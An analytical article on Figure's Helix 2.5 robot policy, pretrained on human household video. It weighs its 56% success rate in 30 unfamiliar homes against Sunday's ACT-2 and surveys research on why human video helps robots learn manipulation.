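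The two factors multiply if every new home needs its own recordings. If Helix 02 needed 100 hours of recordings per home, a number chosen only for illustration, thirty homes would require 3,000 hours, compared with 50 hours in total for Helix 2.5. Each additional home would require another 100 hours for Helix 02 and none for Helix 2.5. This calculation leaves out Index, though. Figure had paid contributors $15 million by August, or $5 million for each of three chores, before computing costs. The approach saves money only if Figure can reuse the same pretrained network for many more chores and homes.

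### What differed between the two models

| | Helix 02 policy | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A vision-language model | Random weights, then pretraining on Index |
| Amount of task-specific data | Full amount | Half |
| Source of that data | The test site | Other locations |
| Test location | One site | 30 homes |

Helix 2.5 had the harder test, so a tie is impressive. With this many differences, however, the tie can't show what Index contributed.

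The recordings are one possible explanation. If they came from several locations, an hour of them may have taught the network more than an hour recorded at a single site. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the from-scratch baseline trained on the same recordings as Helix 2.5 and finished only 8% of its trials. Some pretraining was evidently necessary, but it may not have had to be on Index.

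"Half the data" is also hard to interpret without knowing how Helix 02 performs when trained on less. Recordings from one room become repetitive, and Helix 02 might have scored nearly the same with half of them. In that case, the new model would account for little of the reduction.

The Chinese accounts give neither Helix 02's success rate nor its number of trials, so "similar" is vague too. If each model had 140 trials and a true success rate of 56%, their results could differ by up to 12 percentage points by chance.

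Helix 2.5 failed in 33% to 60% of trials, depending on the chore. If Helix 02's rates really were close, it failed about that often in a place where it had trained. Many of the failures in the 30 homes may then have come from the difficulty of the chores, and fewer from the unfamiliar surroundings.

### Four hours of video

On the day of the announcement, Adcock posted about four hours of video of the robot working in the rented homes. In the footage that 智东西 describes, staff throw objects around a living room, and the robot walks around collecting them in a basket someone hands it. It misses the last object, changes its angle and picks it up on the second try, then sets the basket down in a corner. The whole task takes about a minute and a half.

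The robot straightens the pillows on the bed, flattens the duvet and tidies a corner that hangs over the edge. It spreads out each towel before folding it and smooths the cloth as it goes. It makes almost no mistakes in folding, but takes more than five minutes to fold four towels, an average of more than 75 seconds each.

Footage like this is good evidence that the robot can adjust to what happens. It changes its angle after a miss and, according to 极客公园, steps back and changes its stance when it is badly placed to continue, which a machine replaying a fixed movement would not do.

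The video is poor evidence of how often the robot succeeds, because four hours at normal speed is too short to show the whole test. At five minutes each, the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours. Someone therefore chose what to include, and selective footage can make even a bad policy look good. The baseline's 35 successes would fill about two hours at similar speeds, without showing a single failure.

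Video of every trial, including the failures, would let outsiders check the number of successes and see when staff stepped in. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), a report on a rival home robot, links to a video of every attempt in its test. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) says viewers of robot demonstrations typically don't know how a system was trained, and sometimes can't tell whether a person is controlling it. Figure's video alone wouldn't remove those doubts.

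Figure considers recovery from mistakes an important effect of pretraining on Index, according to 腾讯科技. This is plausible, since people filming their housework drop things and pick them up again, while recordings made to teach a robot one chore may contain few mistakes. But the task-specific data could also have included recoveries, and none of the coverage gives the baseline's recovery rate. Comparing how often each policy recovered from missed grasps in its trials would test Figure's explanation.

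The 56% success rate already includes every retry within the time limit, although 爱范儿 suggests that retrying makes the figure less discouraging because a child also needs several attempts to make a bed properly. Letting the robot start the chore again would raise the rate to 1 − 0.44² = 81% if the second attempt were independent of the first. A restart would help much less if the robot had failed because it couldn't get round a particular bed.

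Critics of earlier Helix videos complained that the robot always worked in a well-lit show flat, and 极客公园's writer thought the 30 homes still looked that way. The writer was judging from selected video, so the test may have included darker or more crowded rooms that weren't shown.

### Tony Zhao on reliability

Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, responded to the results on X by writing that useful work equals generalisation plus reliability. Zhao is a core author of ACT and ALOHA, two well-known systems for teaching robots from demonstrations. 极客公园 reports that the criticism was mainly about the 56%.

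For an owner, the 183 failures matter as much as the 237 successes. At the 40% success rate for toys, a household that had the robot tidy its living room every evening would find the job unfinished on about 18 evenings out of 30. Somebody would have to check every time, which would use up part of the time the robot was meant to save. A failure could also hurt a child or pet, or break something. Sunday had already argued in July that a robot that is 60% reliable at every task may be less useful than one that does fewer valuable tasks reliably.

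Figure could reply that its scoring treats very different failures alike. A toy left under a chair and a robot falling onto the bed each count as one failed trial, though the owner could pick up the toy in ten seconds and the fall could hurt someone. The coverage doesn't break the failures down by type. If most of them were minor omissions, 56% makes the robot look less useful than it is, but if staff often had to step in for safety, Zhao's concern is more serious than readers would think from the percentage.

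Zhao's objection also does not undermine the controlled test, because pretraining on Index can make a policy much better in new homes without making it good enough to sell.

Sunday competes directly with Figure. It is developing Memo, a wheeled home robot, and raised $165 million in 2026 at a $1.15 billion valuation, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). In an earlier public dispute, after Figure announced Helix 02, Zhao asked why the robot handled only plastic tableware, and Adcock responded with a video of it handling glass. Reliability is also the measure on which Sunday's own results look best.

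### How ACT-2's 99% compares

Two months before Figure announced Helix 2.5, Sunday published a test of its ACT-2 model in homes absent from the training data. Its robot Memo folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. It worked at beds, with clothes starting in a pile or a basket. Sunday used a single checkpoint throughout and fixed its grading rules before the test. One annotator graded each attempt and a second reviewed the grade.

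Each attempt involved one garment, while each of Figure's towel trials involved four towels. If successes are independent, Sunday's rate gives a probability of

(778/785)⁴ ≈ 0.96

for four garments in a row, compared with Helix 2.5's 62% for four towels. On the same assumption, Helix 2.5 failed with about 11% of towels and Memo with 0.9% of garments, a twelvefold difference.

Much of that difference could depend on the time limit. Figure allowed three minutes per towel, but Sunday's definition of success has no time limit, and a tenth of Memo's successful folds took longer than 3 minutes 14 seconds. With a strict limit of three minutes per garment, Memo would have succeeded with at most 89% of them. At that rate, it would fold four in a row about 63% of the time, almost exactly Figure's result. If the limit were instead 12 minutes for all four garments, Memo would keep most of its lead, because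 it took a little over nine minutes on average to fold four.

The tasks differ in other ways that favour one robot or the other. A towel is easier to fold than a blouse because it is a plain rectangle, and Sunday's 785 attempts included no towels. Sunday also left out socks and underwear because people usually pair or sort them. Memo has a wheeled base, while Figure 03 must balance on two legs. Sunday had also concentrated on this one chore, repeatedly finding failures on robots at its own premises and training the model to overcome them.

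ACT-2 was also trained on human data, but that data was richer than phone video. According to IT之家, volunteers do housework wearing a sensor glove that costs about $200 to make and has nearly the same structure and sensor layout as Memo's hand. The glove narrows the embodiment gap before training starts, so ACT-2's success is good evidence for learning from human behaviour but weaker evidence for learning from footage like that in Index.

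The comparison does support Zhao's main point. By July 2026, a robot could handle cloth in unfamiliar homes with far fewer failures per item than Helix 2.5 had in September, at least when it could work slowly.

### Nikolai Ensslen on imitation learning

Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder and former chief executive of the motion-control company Synapticon, made a more radical criticism. Ensslen welcomed Figure's decision to publish its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning does not generalise. By Ensslen's definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place, so Helix 2.5, which left 44% of chores unfinished, had not generalised at all.

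The case for this view is that a policy trained to copy movements may never learn why a grasp failed or what the chore is for. In a situation unlike any recording, it may repeat the movement that just failed. More video makes such situations rarer, but homes vary too much to eliminate them, and the policy still cannot reason about what to do in them. 极客公园 writes that GPT-6 has raised expectations here, because it can work out an unfamiliar task from context, try something, and correct itself after feedback.

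But Ensslen's definition combines two different faults. Suppose a robot makes half the beds in its training room and half the beds everywhere else. It is unreliable, but moving to a new home has done it no harm. To separate the two faults, engineers need success rates in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. Sunday measured both for versions of its model with different amounts of pretraining, followed by the same further training:

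| Share of pretraining data | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% | 82 |
| 12% | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| 25% | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| 50% | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The model without pretraining had the weakness Ensslen describes. It folded clothes almost perfectly where it had trained and hardly at all elsewhere. Pretraining removed nearly all of that gap. Each rate comes from only 50 trials, so the final result of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 94%, but this uncertainty is much smaller than a gap of 82 points.

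The coverage of Helix 2.5 doesn't give success rates for both new homes and the rooms where Figure recorded its data. If the robot makes 70% of beds in those rooms, then its 67% in new homes means that it generalises very well but isn't yet very good at making beds. If it makes 98% of them there, Ensslen's criticism is much stronger. The Helix 02 comparison is weak evidence for the first possibility, because a policy trained on site did about equally well, but that was a different model.

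Figure's controlled test also weakens the claim about imitation learning in general. Both policies imitated the same recordings, but their success rates differed greatly depending on the starting weights, so the method can't impose a fixed limit on success.

ACT-2 doesn't fully refute Ensslen, though, because imitation may not have been its only method. IT之家 reports that Memo also practises on its own at Sunday's test site, trying tasks and correcting its errors. Sunday has left a full account of this stage for a separate technical post. If practice produced the last few percentage points of reliability, Ensslen could accept the 99.1% and still maintain that imitation alone falls short. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to use large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. On that view, the way to improve on 56%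 is to add a further stage of training.

Figure's own answer is more data, and Sunday's results partly support it. In a separate and apparently harder test, ACT-2's success rate rose from 44% with a random eighth of the pretraining data to 64% with a random half. Lower validation loss went with higher success, a link missing from the coverage of Figure's scaling experiment. But selection mattered even more than amount, since an eighth chosen for quality gave 76%. Figure may therefore gain as much from improving its filters as from collecting more video.

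Ensslen is now developing humanoid systems too, and would benefit if investors decided that Figure's approach won't work. Figure has an incentive to defend the approach, since it is valued at $39 billion and says it has already built more than 350 Figure 03 robots.

### Tests since September

In autumn 2026, Sunday sent Memo to 20 households from its waiting list. 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that over several weeks the robots did 121 laundry jobs, handled 1,860 garments and had no hardware faults. They used ACT-2 without further training for each home, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. Because the robots were in customers' own homes, the objection about show flats doesn't apply to this trial.

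The 99.8% is a share of working time, so it can't be compared with Figure's 56%. If Memo worked at its July speed, the folding took about 72 hours, and the 0.2% done by remote control came to roughly nine minutes. The average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there must have been at least three. These figures don't measure how many garments Memo folded badly. An average job had 15 garments, and at July's success rate about one job in eight would include at least one failure, which would make the whole job a failure under Figure's all-or-nothing rule.

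Memo did only laundry in the trial, as Sunday notes on its website. 周 mentions an X user who asked whether the robot could also iron or make beds. Sunday has shown ACT-2 vacuuming, tidying toys and making coffee, but had not tested these skills to the same standard by July.

Robots can be more reliable still when they stay in one place. Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*, reports that a robot from the French company Gobano Robotics folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help, with a 99.5% success rate. This is an achievement because folding a towel is one of the trickiest tasks for a robot, as DeGeurin (2026) notes in *Robots are finally folding towels*. But a laundry can keep its tables, lighting and stock of towels the same from day to day. Gobano's robot would need a test in unfamiliar homes before anyone could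 compare its 99.5% with the results of Memo or Helix 2.5.

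## What other experiments say about why human video helps

Helix 2.5 did far better in new homes after pretraining on Index, but Figure's tests don't show what the network learned from the videos. Other research groups have studied this with smaller datasets and simpler robots, and their results only partly agree.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that human video teaches the network to recognize objects. After training on thousands of bedrooms, it can find the edge of a duvet in dim light or against a patterned sheet, so the robot recordings only have to teach the movements. If so, the variety of rooms and objects should matter more than what people do with their hands, and the video should help most in unfamiliar places.

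Another possibility is that human video teaches the robot how tasks are done. Videos show the order of steps, such as smoothing a towel before the next fold, and how people recover when something goes wrong. A robot that learned this would choose the right next step more often and recover from more mistakes, but its grasps would be no more precise.

The boldest explanation is that the network represents human and robot hands in nearly the same way. A human hand closing on a towel corner would produce almost the same numbers inside the network as a robot hand doing so, and whatever the network learned about one would apply to the other. If so, the robot should miss fewer grasps, and poor tracking of human hands should make its grasping worse. All three explanations could be true at once, and each could matter more for some chores than for others.

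All of these explanations predict the gap of 48 percentage points between Helix 2.5 and its from-scratch baseline, so the gap can't distinguish between them. They also all predict that the error on robot actions falls as Index grows. But the recordings Figure held back were probably mostly successful demonstrations, so a lower error on them weakly suggests that Index taught something besides recovery from mistakes. The comparison with Helix 02 doesn't help, because too many things changed at once.

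Figure might learn more without running new trials. If it kept video of the baseline's 385 failures and Helix 2.5's 183, it could count how many failures had each cause. A robot that walks past a toy probably didn't recognise it, and one that starts refolding a finished towel has lost track of the task. One that reaches for the right corner but closes its fingers a centimetre short lacks precision.

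### When robots start to learn from people

Kareer and colleagues made this kind of count in a study published in the 2026 proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference. They fine-tuned π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot policy, on robot recordings mixed with a few hours of human video. For each task, the video showed something missing from the robot recordings.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
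|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, the third is a score for correctly placed items, and the last is sorting accuracy. With two colours of egg and two cartons, 57% is close to guessing. In a fifth task, putting tools into a toolbox and latching it shut, human video raised the progress score by 59 points.

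The main experiment repeated the four comparisons from six starting points. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four had been trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, using only the types of robot in the tests. The sixth had also been trained on recordings from many other types of robot. From each starting point, the team fine-tuned one policy with human video and one without, and measured the effect of the video as the difference between their scores.

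Human video didn't help with no robot pretraining, or with only 25% of it. On the dresser task, the video didn't help at up to 50%, and may even have done harm. From 75% the gains were large, and adding other types of robot increased them further. Egg sorting shows most clearly what the robot pretraining contributed. None of the robot recordings showed sorting, so more robot pretraining hardly helped the policy trained without human video, but it made the network much better at learning to sort from human video.

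The team tested whether the network represented people and robots similarly. They fed images of both into the fine-tuned policies, averaged 200 of the output vectors from the vision-language part, and plotted the averages with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. The groups overlapped more as pretraining became more varied.

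The shared-representation explanation predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove it. Varied pretraining could improve the scores and also cause the overlap, without the overlap contributing to the scores. A t-SNE map also distorts distances, so it can misrepresent the overlap. The evidence that transfer grows is stronger than the evidence that it "emerges" past a threshold. Each result rests on 20 to 40 trials, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 points, which is too large to distinguish a sudden jump from a steady climb.

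The failure counts support a different explanation. Kareer's team separated reasoning failures, where the robot tried the wrong step or chose the wrong place, from dexterity failures, where it tried the right step but fumbled.

| Task | Reasoning failures, without and with human video | Dexterity failures, without and with human video |
|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | 39%, 6% | 29%, 23% |
| Dresser | 62%, 23% | 12%, 26% |
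| Clearing a table | 39%, 13% | 61%, 65% |
| Sorting eggs | 52%, 50% | 43%, 15% |

In three of the four tasks, the video mainly taught the robot what to do. Dexterity failures rose on the dresser task, perhaps because the robot chose the right container for the necklace more often and so more often reached the step where it could fumble it. The exception was the egg task, where the robot became much better at placing eggs gently in the carton.

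For the spice rack and dresser, the policy first writes its next step in words and then produces the movement. It did best when both parts had trained on human video. When only the writing part had, the robot sometimes wrote the right step, "pick up the spice bottle", but reached for a bottle it had already put away.

### Why Helix 2.5 could benefit without robot pretraining

These results seem at first to conflict with Figure's. Human video helped Physical Intelligence's policy only after a lot of robot pretraining, and Helix 2.5 had no robot pretraining.

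The two companies used the video for different purposes, however. Kareer's team had three to five hours per task and needed the network to learn something specific from it during fine-tuning, such as the rule for sorting eggs. Figure had far more video and needed only a good general starting point, because it later used robot recordings to train the network on every chore. Variety in general may be what prepares a network to learn, whether it comes from robots, as at Physical Intelligence, or from people, as at Figure.

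Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, tested a method much closer to Figure's. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. The model pretrained on human video had a 24% lower error in predicting robot actions. On real robots, its success rate was 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones.

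Pretraining on human video alone can therefore work, and can even work better than pretraining on robot data. Unlike Helix 2.5, though, the model started from a network that could already generate video, and its human data included estimated hand movements in the same format as the robot's actions.

More human video kept reducing the error on tasks absent from fine-tuning, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000 hours. The error at 5,000 hours is 24% lower than without pretraining on human video, so the error without it must have been about 0.0268. More than half of the total improvement therefore came from the first 100 hours. Some of that early improvement may have come from adapting to first-person images and the action format, which doesn't require video from thousands of homes.

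The result may also be due to the variety in the human data rather than to the use of human bodies. In two-hour samples of each dataset, the people covered more of the space around them, handled a wider range of objects and spent less time standing idle than the robots did. A robot dataset with as much variety might have done as well, if anyone could afford to collect it.

*Learning from Failure* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that learns to correct its mistakes. The system succeeded 85.3% of the time after pretraining on human video and 61.3% after pretraining on the same amount of robot data. Human video may also be a more efficient way to demonstrate tasks than teleoperation. In *HumanEgo* (2026), the same policy served bread in 95% of trials after 30 minutes of human video, compared with 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation. In *EgoScale*, human pretraining raised average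 task completion by more than 55% over training from scratch, and adding a little matched human and robot data raised it further.

Figure's own 2025 navigation result went further by using no robot demonstrations. After training on video of people moving around Brookfield homes, a robot could respond to spoken requests such as "Walk to the kitchen table" and find its way through clutter. Figure gave no success rates, so it is hard to know how reliable the robot was.

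However, walking carries over to a robot more easily than finger movements do. Recognition is probably enough for much of the task, since the robot mainly needs to spot the table and the gaps between furniture. The same network also handled objects, which earlier versions of Helix had learned to do from teleoperation. If this version also learned that way, it had already trained on images from the robot's cameras, which would have made the transfer easier.

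### π0.5 reached new homes with robot data

Human video isn't the only way to prepare a robot for unfamiliar homes. In April 2025, almost 17 months before Figure announced Helix 2.5, Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* described a wheeled robot with two arms that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data.

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues trained a policy starting from a vision-language model. The most relevant training data was about 400 hours of similar robots doing housework in about 100 homes. It made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first training stage, and the rest came mostly from other robots and the web. They tested the policy in three real homes on putting dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer, with ten trials per task in each home. Scores counted completed steps, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about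 50%. These scores can't be compared with Helix 2.5's 56%, which includes no partial credit.

The experiment on the number of homes is more informative. The team trained versions of the policy on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Each version was trained on the same number of different examples, so any improvement came from the variety of locations, not the amount of data. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the policy did about as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves.

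By that measure, π0.5 lost almost no performance in a new home. But variety in the housework recordings wasn't enough on its own. When Black's team left out the other kinds of data, performance dropped sharply, even for a policy trained on recordings from the test homes.

π0.5 shows that human video is not necessary for working in new homes. It also makes recognition and task knowledge more plausible as explanations for Figure's result, because many rooms and many tasks are what the two companies' datasets have in common. Physical Intelligence's route is harder to extend, though. Every additional home requires someone to bring a robot, while a contributor to Index only needs a phone.

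Later models have overtaken π0.5 on RoboDojo, a benchmark of robot manipulation. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds in 6.9% of trials on average. Xiaomi-1 reaches 13.9% after training on 7,200 hours of robot data and 100,000 hours of egocentric video. The paper's own model reaches 14.4% with about 100 hours of robot data and 15,000 hours of video.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has the highest average in the list, 22.5%. It does best on tasks that need memory or an understanding of open-ended instructions, but succeeds in only 4.0% of the precision tasks, compared with 22.3% for Sun's model. General knowledge seems to help much more with deciding what to do than with doing it accurately.

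### Do the hand movements matter?

If video only teaches recognition, a network could ignore what the hands do. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 hours of video of people cooking. Several cameras filmed each person, so the team could calculate hand positions much more accurately than from one view. They trained policies on this video and robot demonstrations of six tasks, such as stacking, pouring and handling a book.

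With 150 robot demonstrations per task, the human video raised the average success rate from 12% to about 42%. When the team replaced the accurate hand positions with estimates from a single camera, the rate was 25%. Both versions used the same images, so the hand movements must have contributed. This matters for Index because most of its footage probably comes from a single camera. If Figure does estimate hand positions, better estimates might help as much as more video.

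The type of error also suggests that movement carried over from the human video. In five of the six tasks, every failure by the policy without human video was a near miss of a few centimetres. Adding the video raised success on those tasks from 29% to 83%. The team looked only at settings where the video had clearly helped, so the gain is exaggerated. A policy can also narrowly miss because it misjudges the distance to an unfamiliar object, which is an error in perception rather than movement.

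Kareer's robots mostly made better choices, while these robots became more accurate, possibly because the two policies started with different abilities. Physical Intelligence's policy had trained on a lot of robot data and could already grasp things fairly well, whereas a policy with 150 demonstrations had much more to learn about where to put its gripper. Human video may help with whatever the robot data leaves out. If so, Helix 2.5, which had no robot pretraining, could have improved in both ways.

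The cooking study also points to a limit on how much humans and robots should share a representation. The success rate was 17.5% when human and robot actions passed through the same input and output layers, as in some leading policies, and about 42% when each body had separate layers. People and robots move differently in the same situation, so a network that can't tell them apart learns a compromise that suits neither. Sharing what the network learns about objects such as towels is useful, but the network also has to distinguish which body it is controlling.

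But human video can help even without data on hand positions. Sun's team trained a world-action model, which predicts both future video frames and a robot's next movements. Without any human video, its average success rate on RoboDojo was 3.2%. Pretraining on 15,000 hours of video with no information about actions raised this to 9.5%. Training instead on hand movements from 12,000 of those hours, along with some robot data, raised it only to 6.4%. Using both stages gave 10.8%.

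To predict the next frames, a network must learn how objects respond when people push, lift or fold them. This knowledge falls between recognition and task knowledge, and a robot can use it whatever its hands look like. Figure's disclosures don't rule out that it pretrained Helix 2.5 to predict future frames. If it did, Sun's results make it more plausible that the method worked.

The prediction task may matter as well. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) compared networks pretrained to predict within one video with networks pretrained to predict across two videos of different people doing the same task. When the robot was given demonstrations to follow at double speed, the single-video networks did no better than networks with no pretraining (30.3% and 30.7%), while the cross-video networks kept most of their advantage. Both kinds of pretraining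 used equally varied data, so variety can't explain why the cross-video networks learned something less tied to a particular body.

### More places or more hours

Several experiments test the effect of adding places to a dataset separately from the effect of adding hours of video. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues (2026) had 16 people fold clothes and put cups on saucers in 16 scenes. With the same people, adding scenes reduced the network's error in scenes outside the training data. Adding hours in the same scenes helped at first, but soon made little difference. Adding people improved predictions for new people, but helped less with new scenes once the data covered more places. The team measured how well the network predicted human movements, so these results don't show how a robot would perform.

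Experiments with robots also suggest that variety matters. Black's team got better results when the same number of examples came from more locations, and *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites other studies of robot data in which variety mattered more than volume. In the cooking study, 28 hours of natural video gave about twice the success rate of 145 hours from a laboratory (42% versus 19%), although the two datasets also differed in their tasks and hand tracking.

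Adding tasks has had less consistent effects. Sun's team started with 1,000 hours of video covering 500 common tasks. In one series, they kept the same tasks and increased the video to 4,000 hours. In the other, they added rarer tasks until they had 6,000 tasks and 12,000 hours.

| Training video | Generalisation score | Long-task score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1,000 hours | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| 500 tasks, 4,000 hours | 7.8 | 16.2 |
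| 6,000 tasks, 12,000 hours | 7.0 | 16.2 |

Training on three times as much video, with twelve times as many tasks, did no better than training on more video of common tasks. The precision score fell as rare tasks were added. Video of unusual tasks may teach little about placing a cup accurately, while taking up training time that could have gone to common movements.

Index has an average of 8.6 hours of video per environment, about twice the roughly four hours per home in π0.5's housework data. If "environment" and "home" are defined similarly, these findings suggest that filming in new homes would help Helix more than filming longer in the same ones. But the quotas that stop common chores from crowding out rare ones could give the rare ones too large a share of the video. Nobody outside Figure knows whether the videos of oil changes and cat litter make the robot better at folding towels,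 and Sun's evidence suggests they could make it slightly worse.

### Cases where human video helped little

Most published results are positive, but there are exceptions. In several laboratories, Punamiya's team trained three types of robot with human video. Performance usually improved, by up to 30%, but one robot became worse at packing a grocery bag. The team suspects that this robot's physical limitations had forced its operators to pack differently from the people in the videos.

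The same study found that eight hours of varied human video helped little unless the team also had human video recorded in the same setting as the robot demonstrations. Adding two hours of this matched video made the varied video useful. Figure hasn't reported using matched video. Index may be large enough to work without it, or the robot recordings of each chore may have been enough to link the human video to the robot.

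Human video also doesn't remove the need for robot data. Sun's team used 500 human demonstrations of folding cloth, filmed to match the robot's task. A policy trained on these and 100 robot demonstrations succeeded 80% of the time in familiar conditions and 60% with new cloths. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the policy failed. But when it was first trained on thousands of hours of other human video and about 90 hours of robot recordings, the 20 demonstrations were enough for 80% success in both conditions. The round percentages suggest few trials, but the result resembles Figure's claim that broad training first makes a small amount of robot data more useful.

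Li, Li and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*. They pretrained small networks on human recordings and tested them on 20 simulated robot tasks. Networks trained on 40,000 recordings succeeded 50.0% of the time. A carefully selected set of 5,000 gave 54.3%, only 0.6 percentage points more than a random 5,000. Training for eight times as long on the full set made almost no difference.

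Chance could explain all of these differences. The team trained each type of network three times, and the three networks that used the random 5,000 recordings scored 58.8%, 55.4% and 46.8%, a spread of 12 points that came only from repeating the training. Helix 2.5's lead over its baseline is four times as large, so bad luck in one run is unlikely to explain it. But many smaller effects in this field could disappear if someone repeated the training.

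The same team tried to test whether pretraining helped by improving the robot's use of images. If so, it should have helped more when they hid the exact positions of objects and left the robot only its camera. Hiding the positions reduced the benefit of pretraining by 18 points in one run and increased it by one point in the other. But this is poor evidence against the idea that pretraining helps Helix 2.5 through better recognition, because the team kept only the network's middle layers and discarded the part that had learned to process human video.

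### What a camera can't record

Suppose someone holds up a wet towel that weighs half a kilogram by pinching it between two fingers. The towel stays up if

2μ*N* ≥ *mg*,

where *N* is the force of each finger, μ is how well the cloth resists slipping, *m* is the towel's mass and *g* is gravity. The weight *mg* is 4.9 newtons. With a μ of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons, and with a slippery cloth and a μ of 0.25, with 9.8. The two grips look almost identical on video. A network can see that the towel didn't fall, but not how hard anyone squeezed or how close it came to slipping.

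In human video, the hand also usually blocks the view of the point of contact. Small cameras worn on the palm side of the wrist can recover some of that view. Kareer's team found that these cameras improved transfer for clearing a table and tidying a dresser, but made no difference for the tasks with spices or eggs.

Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, measured how much this limits learning. They trained models to predict how a video continues, given the person's body movements, and compared the predicted outlines of hands and objects with the real ones. A perfect overlap would score 1, but tracking errors limit the achievable score to about 0.9. As the data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, the score approached a limit of about 0.8 for hands but only 0.57 for objects. In one example, the model predicts the position of the hands almost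 exactly, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout.

A larger model helped only slightly. Dong's team estimates that closing the gap through size alone would take about 10,000 times as many parameters. They attribute the gap partly to hidden contacts and forces, and partly to properties such as mass and stiffness, which nobody can reliably judge from one image.

A robot policy has an easier task than these models. It receives a new image many times a second and can correct its movements, so it doesn't have to predict the shape of a towel several seconds ahead. But the finding fits the pattern in Kareer's failure counts, where a robot learned what to do from human video more reliably than it learned how to handle objects.

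Figure 03's touch sensors and palm cameras provide some of the information that the videos lack. Figure credits them with letting Helix 02 pick out single pills, push a set volume from a syringe and separate small objects in a cluttered pile. The robot doesn't need these sensors much for toys, towels and bedding, because it can grip cloth twice as hard as necessary without damaging it. Pretraining on video should help less with an egg or a wine glass, where the range of suitable force is much narrower.
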